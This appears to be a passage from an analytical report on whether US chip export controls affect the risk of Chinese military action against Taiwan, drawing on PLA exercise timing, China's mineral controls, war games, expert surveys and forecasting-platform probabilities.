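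Visits, speeches and arms sales are common, so it is easy to find a political trigger for an exercise afterwards. An exercise that Beijing might have held but didn't is therefore more informative. The "A" in Strait Thunder-2025A suggested that a "B" would follow, and many analysts expected it after Lai's National Day speech in October 2025, but China never held it. Lin and colleagues think this was partly because Lai left out his usual statement that Taiwan and China are "not subordinate to each other". They add that the Trump administration was being cautious about Taiwan at the time. Washington had extended its blacklist less than two weeks before the speech, so if chip restrictions were an important trigger, October 2025 would have been a natural time for an exercise.

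Justice Mission 2025 is also hard to attribute to chip controls. The exercise rehearsed a blockade and covered a larger area than any other named exercise in recent years. China fired 27 rockets into waters north of Taiwan, and the exercise disrupted 857 international flights. It took place three weeks after Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, so any goodwill that decision created in Beijing did not offset the arms sale.

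Some political events do not lead to an exercise. China held no named exercise between January and September 2026, although six foreign navies sent warships through the strait in that period. The New Zealand transit of 18 September came at the end of four busy days with 82 flights, but Taiwan was firing missiles in its own exercises on three of those days, and Xi was about to visit Washington.

The exercise of early November 2026 fits neither pattern well. *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) reports that Taiwan counted 49 aircraft on 2 November, the most on any day that year. A Taiwanese security official said Chinese forces had simulated attacks on foreign militaries and on cities, including Taiwan's, and that a submarine had test-fired an intercontinental missile. The Straits Times' *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials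 say* reports that officials in Taipei saw the exercise as pressure before upcoming international meetings. China's defence ministry had described the carrier's deployment in October as an annual routine, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says China is conducting ‘area denial’ drills in Western Pacific*. The exercise began two weeks before Washington issued its rule on renting chips.

### Why so few cases cannot settle the cause

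Eight of the exercises took place between October 2022 and the end of November 2026. The sixty-day periods after each tightening of the controls covered about 28 per cent of that time. If the controls had no effect, about two of the eight exercises would have fallen in those periods by chance. Two did, in August 2023 and December 2024.

That result is also compatible with a substantial effect. If each tightening doubled the rate of large exercises for sixty days, the expected number in those periods would be about three and a half, but there would still be two or fewer about a quarter of the time. It would take many more years of exercises to distinguish a doubling from no effect.

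The result also depends on what counts as a tightening. The United States blacklisted dozens of Chinese companies, including several in AI and supercomputing, a week before Strait Thunder-2025A. Japan announced its own equipment controls eight days before Joint Sword. If every such step counted, nearly every exercise would follow soon after a restriction, because restrictions are so frequent.

Seasonal timing could also create a false connection between the controls and Chinese exercises. Autumn is the usual peak season for the exercises, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan watching for large-scale PLA drills as peak season nears* (2026), and the weather in the strait is generally calmer late in the year. Washington issued its three big packages of controls and the rule on renting chips between October and December. Some exercises would therefore have followed new controls even if the controls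 had no influence on Chinese commanders.

The December 2024 deployment is the military action most likely to have been a response to the export controls, since it began a week after the third US package of controls. But Lai had also just stopped in Hawaii and Guam, and a Taiwanese security official said at the time that Beijing had been planning the operation since October.

Diplomacy may be hiding a real effect of the export controls on PLA flights near Taiwan, because the PLA seems to fly less while Xi is meeting Trump. Only 15 aircraft appeared between 24 and 28 September 2026, during and just after Xi's visit to Washington. About four a day appeared between 14 and 20 November, when Xi was hosting Trump in Shenzhen and Washington issued its new rule. Beijing might have responded to the rule with more aircraft if there had been no summit that week, although it could also have sent them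 afterwards. It held two patrols after the summit, of 24 and 33 aircraft, but it had been holding such patrols several times a month since July.

Exercises are an imperfect measure of the incentive to use force. They send political messages as well as prepare for war, and leaders who had privately decided to attack might stop sending those messages. The tables are better evidence of what provokes Beijing in the short run than of whether four years of controls have slowly changed its plans.

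### Answering chip controls with mineral controls

China's trade measures have followed the controls much more closely. China announced export controls on gallium and germanium three days after the Dutch rules of June 2023, and on graphite three days after the second US package. It banned some mineral exports to the United States one day after the third. The October 2025 measures on rare earths came ten days after Washington extended its blacklist. Few observers doubted that these steps were retaliation, though Beijing usually described them as protecting its national security.

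The gallium and germanium rules worked much like the American ones. Exporters had to apply for a licence and identify the final user, and shipments stopped for a time while officials processed the first applications. Both elements are used in chips and military electronics. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). American buyers therefore had few other sources of gallium.

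Rare earths gave Beijing more leverage. They are metals used in strong magnets for cars, missiles and factory machines, and China refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025 it required export licences for seven of them in response to Trump's tariffs. Foreign carmakers soon ran short of magnets.

In October 2025 Beijing extended its controls to five more rare earths and claimed authority over some goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. Officials would have decided case by case whether to allow exports to companies making chips at 14 nanometres or below. That would have given Beijing a say over TSMC's materials, just as the foreign direct product rule gives Washington a say over TSMC's customers. Trump responded by threatening an extra tariff of 100 per cent on Chinese goods.

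After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, China suspended the October rules and then its ban on mineral exports to the United States, while Washington suspended the blacklist extension. The April 2025 licensing system stayed in place. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund pointed out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that a ban on supplying the US military also remained.

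The confrontation gave Beijing evidence that it could push back against American technology restrictions without using force. Beijing did not get the main chip controls lifted, but Washington withdrew a new restriction and offered China the H200 less than six weeks later. Nvidia had also lobbied hard for those sales. China has less need of a blockade when it has this economic leverage, at least until the United States and its partners open enough mines and refineries elsewhere.

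### The response to the rule of November 2026

By November 2026 the truce rested on what The Business Times calls a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions and China would keep exporting minerals. Both sides had complaints, and US officials said rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly.

Trump and Xi had a lot of diplomatic progress to protect. The Shenzhen meeting was their third of the year, and they were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the first two meetings, in May and September, produced a Board of Trade, a plan to reduce tariffs on $30 billion of goods and an agreement to communicate better about AI risks. They also extended the trade truce to 10 January 2027.

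Washington announced the rule on renting chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China's foreign ministry called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). But China's own rules of October 2025 had claimed a similar reach. Beijing had threatened countermeasures, yet Xi received Trump warmly and met him at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012.

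On 24 November the commerce ministry extended its suspension of the minerals ban for two months. The suspension was due to expire on 27 November, and Beijing could have retaliated by letting the ban return automatically. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes a researcher at an institute under the ministry who described the extension as goodwill. Glaser noted that the new expiry date roughly matches the end of the tariff truce, so the extension also lets Beijing revive the threat within weeks.

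Several things may explain the restraint. Washington presented the rule as closing loopholes, which let Beijing avoid treating it as a breach of the truce. Jensen Huang, who had long opposed strict chip controls, returned as Nvidia's chief executive on 23 November with Trump's help, after resigning earlier that month. Chinese leaders may also have seen some benefit at home. Shares in SMIC rose by as much as 9 per cent after the announcement because investors expected more demand for Chinese chips, though shares in two Chinese AI developers fell by more than 6 per cent. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong said that China's priority was to end its reliance on the United States within two to three years. If he is right, Beijing has a reason to keep the peace until it has done so.

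China's restraint may not last. On 25 November the US government announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity. Fakti.bg reports that Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute expects Congress to pass further chip restrictions and thinks the administration may decide on its $14 billion arms package for Taiwan after the G20 summit. If new chip controls and a large arms sale come at the same time, outsiders will find it even harder to tell which one China is responding to.

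### Foreign chips that Beijing keeps out

Beijing, too, has restricted China's access to foreign AI chips. Two weeks after Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume in July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip, which Nvidia denied. Officials then asked Chinese companies to justify buying it when domestic chips were available. That autumn, the press reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centres in the early stages of construction to remove foreign AI chips.

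China similarly resisted the H200, starting in January 2026, when customs officials stopped shipments. The H200s held up in Hong Kong have roughly two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's expected output for the year.

Beijing's most obvious motive for keeping foreign chips out is to protect Huawei's market. Another is to guard against the risk that Washington could withdraw the licences, leaving Chinese companies with data centres they could not expand or repair. Keeping the chips out reduces China's dependence on them before anyone can exploit it. Beijing then has less reason to fear a cut-off in peacetime, but it would also lose less from one in a war.

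In September 2026, Chinese regulators were considering going further by banning the use of overseas foundries. Sherry Hsiao of CFR sees the proposal as a sign that Xi's ambitions don't stem from a wish to seize TSMC, because the ban would cut Chinese companies off from TSMC's fabs.

Her inference is reasonable with regard to capturing TSMC's fabs, since Chinese designers who had stopped working with TSMC would lose the practical knowledge needed to use its production lines after an invasion. But the proposal might never become a rule, and US foundry rules already keep many Chinese designs out of TSMC, so Beijing would give up less than it seems. Beijing could also want domestic fabs now and still welcome gaining TSMC's later.

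China might still want to stop the fabs to deny chips to the United States. In that case, it would want its own companies to leave TSMC first, so that a blockade would hurt American AI more than Chinese AI. The proposed ban would make them leave. Beijing's conduct therefore makes an invasion to capture the fabs look less likely, but it is consistent with preparing for a blockade.

China's actions since 2022 are equally compatible with ordinary industrial policy. China was pursuing self-sufficiency in chips long before American AI companies depended on Taiwan as they do now, and it has done the same in grain, energy and aircraft. A government preparing to cut off the world's supply within a year or two might also be expected to stockpile the best chips while it could. Holding up the H200s seems to be only weak evidence against such a plan, because chips in Hong Kong are already on Chinese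 territory and Beijing could release them in a crisis.

### The order to be ready by 2027

William Burns, then director of the CIA, said publicly in February 2023 that Xi had ordered the PLA to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. In October 2020, the Communist Party had already made 2027 a target for military modernisation, and in March 2021 a US admiral warned Congress that China might move against Taiwan within six years. The 2027 goal predates the chip controls, so they cannot have caused it.

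US intelligence agencies' latest public assessment is that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification (quoted in The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*). The assessment came after more than three years of controls, which suggests that fear of American AI has not persuaded Beijing that it must act before a certain date.

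Intelligence agencies can track ships more reliably than they can judge what a leader intends, and Xi could change his plans quickly. They predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine largely because they could watch the troops and supplies gather, and an invasion of Taiwan would need even larger preparations. The published judgement about 2027 concerns an invasion, but a blockade would give much less warning. In early November 2026 China had more than 100 ships at sea in the region without announcing an exercise.

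## War games, expert surveys and forecasts

Researchers outside government also use war games, expert surveys and forecasts to try to judge what China might do. Most of this work concerns how a war over Taiwan would go or how likely it is. Hardly any of it bears directly on whether chip controls make war more likely.

### A game about Taiwan's chip industry

In a war game, teams play governments or armed forces, and a control team or a set of rules decides what their moves achieve. The game closest to this subject took place online in April 2021. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, ran it and described it in *When the Chips Are Down* (2022). Thirty people from government, industry and civil society formed American, Chinese and Taiwanese teams.

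The game's scenario began in January 2025. After a political crisis over US support for Taiwan, corrupted code halted production at three TSMC fabs for two months, and nobody knew whether a cyberattack had caused it. The game had four turns, each representing a year. In each turn, the teams chose diplomatic, economic, military or other actions, named a target and explained the effect they wanted. CNAS staff decided what happened, using a simple model of the chip industry that tracked output, demand, technology, company finances and public opinion.

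CNAS (2022) concluded from a game that China would probably combine economic, political and military pressure to gain control of Taiwan's chip industry without a war. Wccftech's *TSMC Chip Production Disrupted For Two Months In Imaginary Simulation Studying Competition* reports that the Chinese team used military moves to support its other actions or to distract from them. The American and Taiwanese teams disagreed over a plan to build leading-edge fabs abroad. The Chinese team stayed below the threshold of war, but this is unsurprising because CNAS designed the game to study Chinese pressure below that threshold.

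The scenario did not include chip controls, and the first ones came eighteen months after the game. The teams could impose sanctions, but CNAS ran the game only once, so the outcome can't be compared with one under different rules. CNAS calls the outcome "merely indicative".

Global Taiwan Institute's *In the Taiwan Strait, Semiconductors are Secondary* (2022) criticises CNAS for overstating the role of chips in the dispute. It considers a hypothetical deal in which Beijing secures a reliable supply of advanced chips by accepting Taiwan's permanent separation, and concludes that Xi would almost certainly refuse. The argument is persuasive about what Beijing wants most, but not about when or how Beijing would act.

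Other exercises have examined the consequences of losing Taiwan's chips. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes one in which US officials and people from industries that use chips had to respond to a Chinese attempt at unification and found no good short-term options. DIGITIMES reported that a 2023 exercise in Taiwan examined how a blockade would affect the supply of materials to the fabs and the island's chip exports. Both exercises began after China had decided to act, so neither could show what might lead to that decision.

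### Games that begin after Beijing has decided

The two best-known series of games, both from CSIS, also start at that point. *The First Battle of the Next War*, by Cancian and Heginbotham, describes 24 runs of a Chinese invasion set in 2026. Each turn covered three and a half days, and most games lasted three to four weeks of game time, according to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*. The combat rules drew partly on similar operations in past wars. In most runs, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. China also lost heavily.

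CSIS varied military and political conditions in these games, but not chip controls. If Chinese planners expected similar results, they would have a strong reason not to invade, whatever they thought about American AI.

The second series, published in July 2025, simulated a blockade in 2028. In *Lights Out?*, Cancian (2025) reports on 26 games, each covering up to 20 weeks. In most of them, CSIS fixed how far each side would escalate, from coastguard boardings to attacks on bases in Japan and on the Chinese mainland. In five "free-play" games, the teams decided how far to escalate. Two of these became full-scale wars, although the players were mostly reluctant to escalate, according to Overt Defense's *What If China Blockaded of Taiwan?* (2025).

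In the war games, if a blockade let no ships through and Taiwan had made no special preparations, its coal would run out in the ninth week. Electricity would then fall to 20 per cent of normal, too little for any manufacturing, including chips, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025). In one game with American convoys, electricity fell to 35 per cent and later recovered completely, according to CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025). The convoys lost more than a hundred merchant ships, and each side lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships.

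CSIS mainly examined whether Taiwan could hold out, but the fabs would stop long before the island ran out of food. In the convoy game, China would have interrupted chip production for months, plus the time the fabs needed to restart, but it would have had to fight a major naval battle, which would be a large sacrifice for slowing American AI.

Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who discussed the games at the launch, described a milder option in which China could call its operation a quarantine within its own territory and justify it by alleging violations of Chinese law, for example on making or exporting chips. Beijing could then use the export controls as a pretext, by accusing TSMC of breaking Chinese law by complying with them, even if the controls played no part in Beijing's decision to act.

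None of the CSIS blockade games tested whether chip controls could cause a blockade. The controls were not a variable, and the scenario has Xi decide to act "for whatever reason". CSIS's *Lights Out?* (2025) also says that the project does not argue that a blockade is likely.

The people playing China are another limitation. Retired American generals and admirals and former Pentagon officials commanded both sides in many of the invasion games, according to the Washington Examiner's *War games find US and Taiwan can fend off China*. They know a good deal about the PLA's ships and missiles, but much less about how Xi weighs risks or what he hears about AI. This is a limited problem in a game about whether a landing force would survive, but it would be a much bigger one in a game about whether Chinese leaders would panic over an American breakthrough, because the players' own beliefs about AI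 would largely decide the outcome.

### Scenarios of an AI race

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, shows what such panic might look like. In it, China is short of compute and steals a leading American model. Washington retaliates with cyberattacks, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. Kokotajlo's team also ran tabletop exercises in which players acted out a race to superintelligence.

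A scenario of this kind can help check whether the argument about a closing window is consistent, because writing one requires specifying who learns what and when, but it is not evidence that the events are likely. Adding detail makes a story less probable, though more convincing. If each of six steps has a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance that all six happen is only about 12 per cent.

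### What specialists told CSIS

CSIS and a Taiwanese partner institute surveyed 52 American and 35 Taiwanese experts between 28 November and 15 December 2023, a few weeks after the second package of US controls (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2024). Each figure in the table is the share of experts who agreed, and a quarantine is a coastguard operation that restricts trade.

| Statement | US experts | Taiwanese experts |
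|---|---|---|
| China is now able to carry out a quarantine | 90% | 62% |
| China is now able to carry out a blockade | 80% | 60% |
| China is now able to carry out an invasion | 27% | 17% |
| If Beijing wants to punish Taiwan, a distant blockade is likely within five years | 23% | 51% |
| If Beijing wants unification at once, a distant blockade is likely within five years | 73% | 77% |
| If Beijing wants unification at once, a blockade with heavy fighting is likely within five years | About 80% | About 80% |
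| A blockade alone could not achieve unification | 60% | 69% |
| A long economic slump in China would make force more likely | 21% | Under a third |
| A long economic slump in China would make force less likely | 29% | 34% |

The 80 per cent figure is the share of experts who considered a blockade likely if Beijing had already decided to force unification immediately, not the chance of a blockade. When CSIS changed only Beijing's aim, the share of American experts who expected a distant blockade rose from 23 to 73 per cent. If fear of American AI made an attack more likely, it would do so largely by changing that aim, which the experts had to take as given.

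The published results contain no question about chips or export controls. On the closest topic, an economic slump, CSIS asked, "how does this impact the likelihood of China using force against Taiwan?" Half of the American experts expected no major effect, and more of the rest expected restraint than aggression. This is weak evidence against the idea that economic harm from the controls would push China into war. But a slump does not imply that the United States is about to gain a permanent advantage, so the answers provide little evidence about whether fear of being left behind would.

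Specialists treated a political trigger differently in an earlier poll. CSIS's *Survey Results* reports that 77 per cent of 64 experts thought China would invade immediately if Taiwan declared independence. The survey ran from 10 August to 8 September 2022, ending a month before the first chip controls.

The latest survey, *Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026), polled 79 former officials and China specialists between 1 and 18 December 2025. About 41 per cent said the risk of a US-China conflict over Taiwan was higher for the next three years than it had been a year earlier, and 24 per cent said it was lower. These figures do not measure how much the risk had changed. Sixty-eight per cent thought China now saw the United States as less committed to Taiwan, which could explain some of the pessimism without reference to chips.

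That survey covered China's controls on rare earths but not American controls on chips. On 8 December, in the middle of the survey, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, but the published totals do not separate answers given before the announcement from those given after. Comparing the three surveys does not show the effect of the controls either, because CSIS asked different people different questions each time.

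Specialists also disagree about the near future. Only 13 per cent of those surveyed in December 2025 thought Xi's purges would prevent the PLA from using significant force within two years. Three months later the analyst Amanda Hsiao argued that the purges had in effect ruled out an invasion for at least two years, according to Improve the News' *Will There be a Military Crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026?*. The two views are easier to reconcile if the surveyed experts were thinking of a blockade or missile strikes. Asia Society's *The Stakes* considered a continued status quo the most likely outcome for 2026.

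### Probabilities from forecasting platforms

Users of forecasting platforms give numerical probabilities rather than choosing between "likely" and "unlikely". Anyone can publish a probability on Metaculus, which later scores it. Its main invasion question is *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022), and a separate question covers a blockade, *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* (2023). The RAND Forecasting Initiative collects estimates in a similar way. Polymarket users bet money, so the price of a bet is a rough probability. The Polymarket figures below come from Project Muninn's *Recent PLA Military Activity* (2026) and from an unofficial copy of Polymarket's *Will China blockade Taiwan by in 2026?*.

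| Platform | Event | Date of forecast | Probability | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Full-scale invasion by 2028 | 26 October 2025 | 15% | 858 forecasters |
| Metaculus | Full-scale blockade before 2030 | 18 November 2025 | 40% | 90 forecasters |
| Metaculus | Full-scale blockade before 2035 | 18 November 2025 | 70% | 90 forecasters |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Invasion, blockade or attack on the main island within six months | 19 December 2025 | 1% | No figure |
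| Polymarket | Invasion by the end of 2026 | 11 April 2026 | 9% | $19.6 million in bets |
| Polymarket | Blockade in 2026 | 2026 | 7% | About $22,600 in bets |

These forecasts are hard to reconcile. If the risk stayed at 1 per cent every six months, as in the RAND forecast, the chance of any attack by the end of 2029 would be about 8 per cent. To reach Metaculus's 40 per cent for a blockade alone, the risk would have to average about 6 per cent every six months. Forecasters may expect the risk to rise sharply later in the decade, but few of them answered the blockade question. Polymarket's price for an invasion was higher than its price for a blockade, whereas the experts in the CSIS surveys thought a blockade was more likely. However, so little money was bet on the Polymarket blockade question that its price is weak evidence.

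Differing definitions of a blockade also make these sources harder to compare. On Polymarket, stopping normal foreign commercial traffic to Taiwan's main ports or airports for 24 hours would count as a blockade. That is much shorter than the 20 weeks CSIS simulated, and a one-day stoppage would barely affect the supply of AI chips.

The forecasts hardly moved when the controls changed. The RAND consensus was 1 per cent on both 1 and 19 December 2025, before and after the H200 decision. On Metaculus, the chance of a blockade before 2030 appears to have been 40 per cent in January 2025, and it was the same in November, after Washington had restricted the H20 and then allowed it again. The estimate for 2035 rose from 60 to 70 per cent over those months, but much else happened too, and some forecasters may not have updated their numbers.

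A moderate effect could easily go unnoticed in such figures. If the controls had raised the risk of invasion by a tenth, Metaculus's forecast of 15 per cent would have been 13.6 per cent without them. Rounding would have hidden the same effect in the RAND forecast.

A conditional forecast could address the controls more directly, by giving one probability of war if Washington tightens them and another if it does not. On a similar Metaculus question, 19 forecasters put the chance of an invasion at 10 per cent if China renounces force and 41 per cent if it does not. Much of that gap probably reflects the many other ways in which a government willing to make that promise would differ from today's. Forecasts conditional on chip controls would have the same weakness, since Washington is more likely to tighten them when relations with Beijing are already getting worse.
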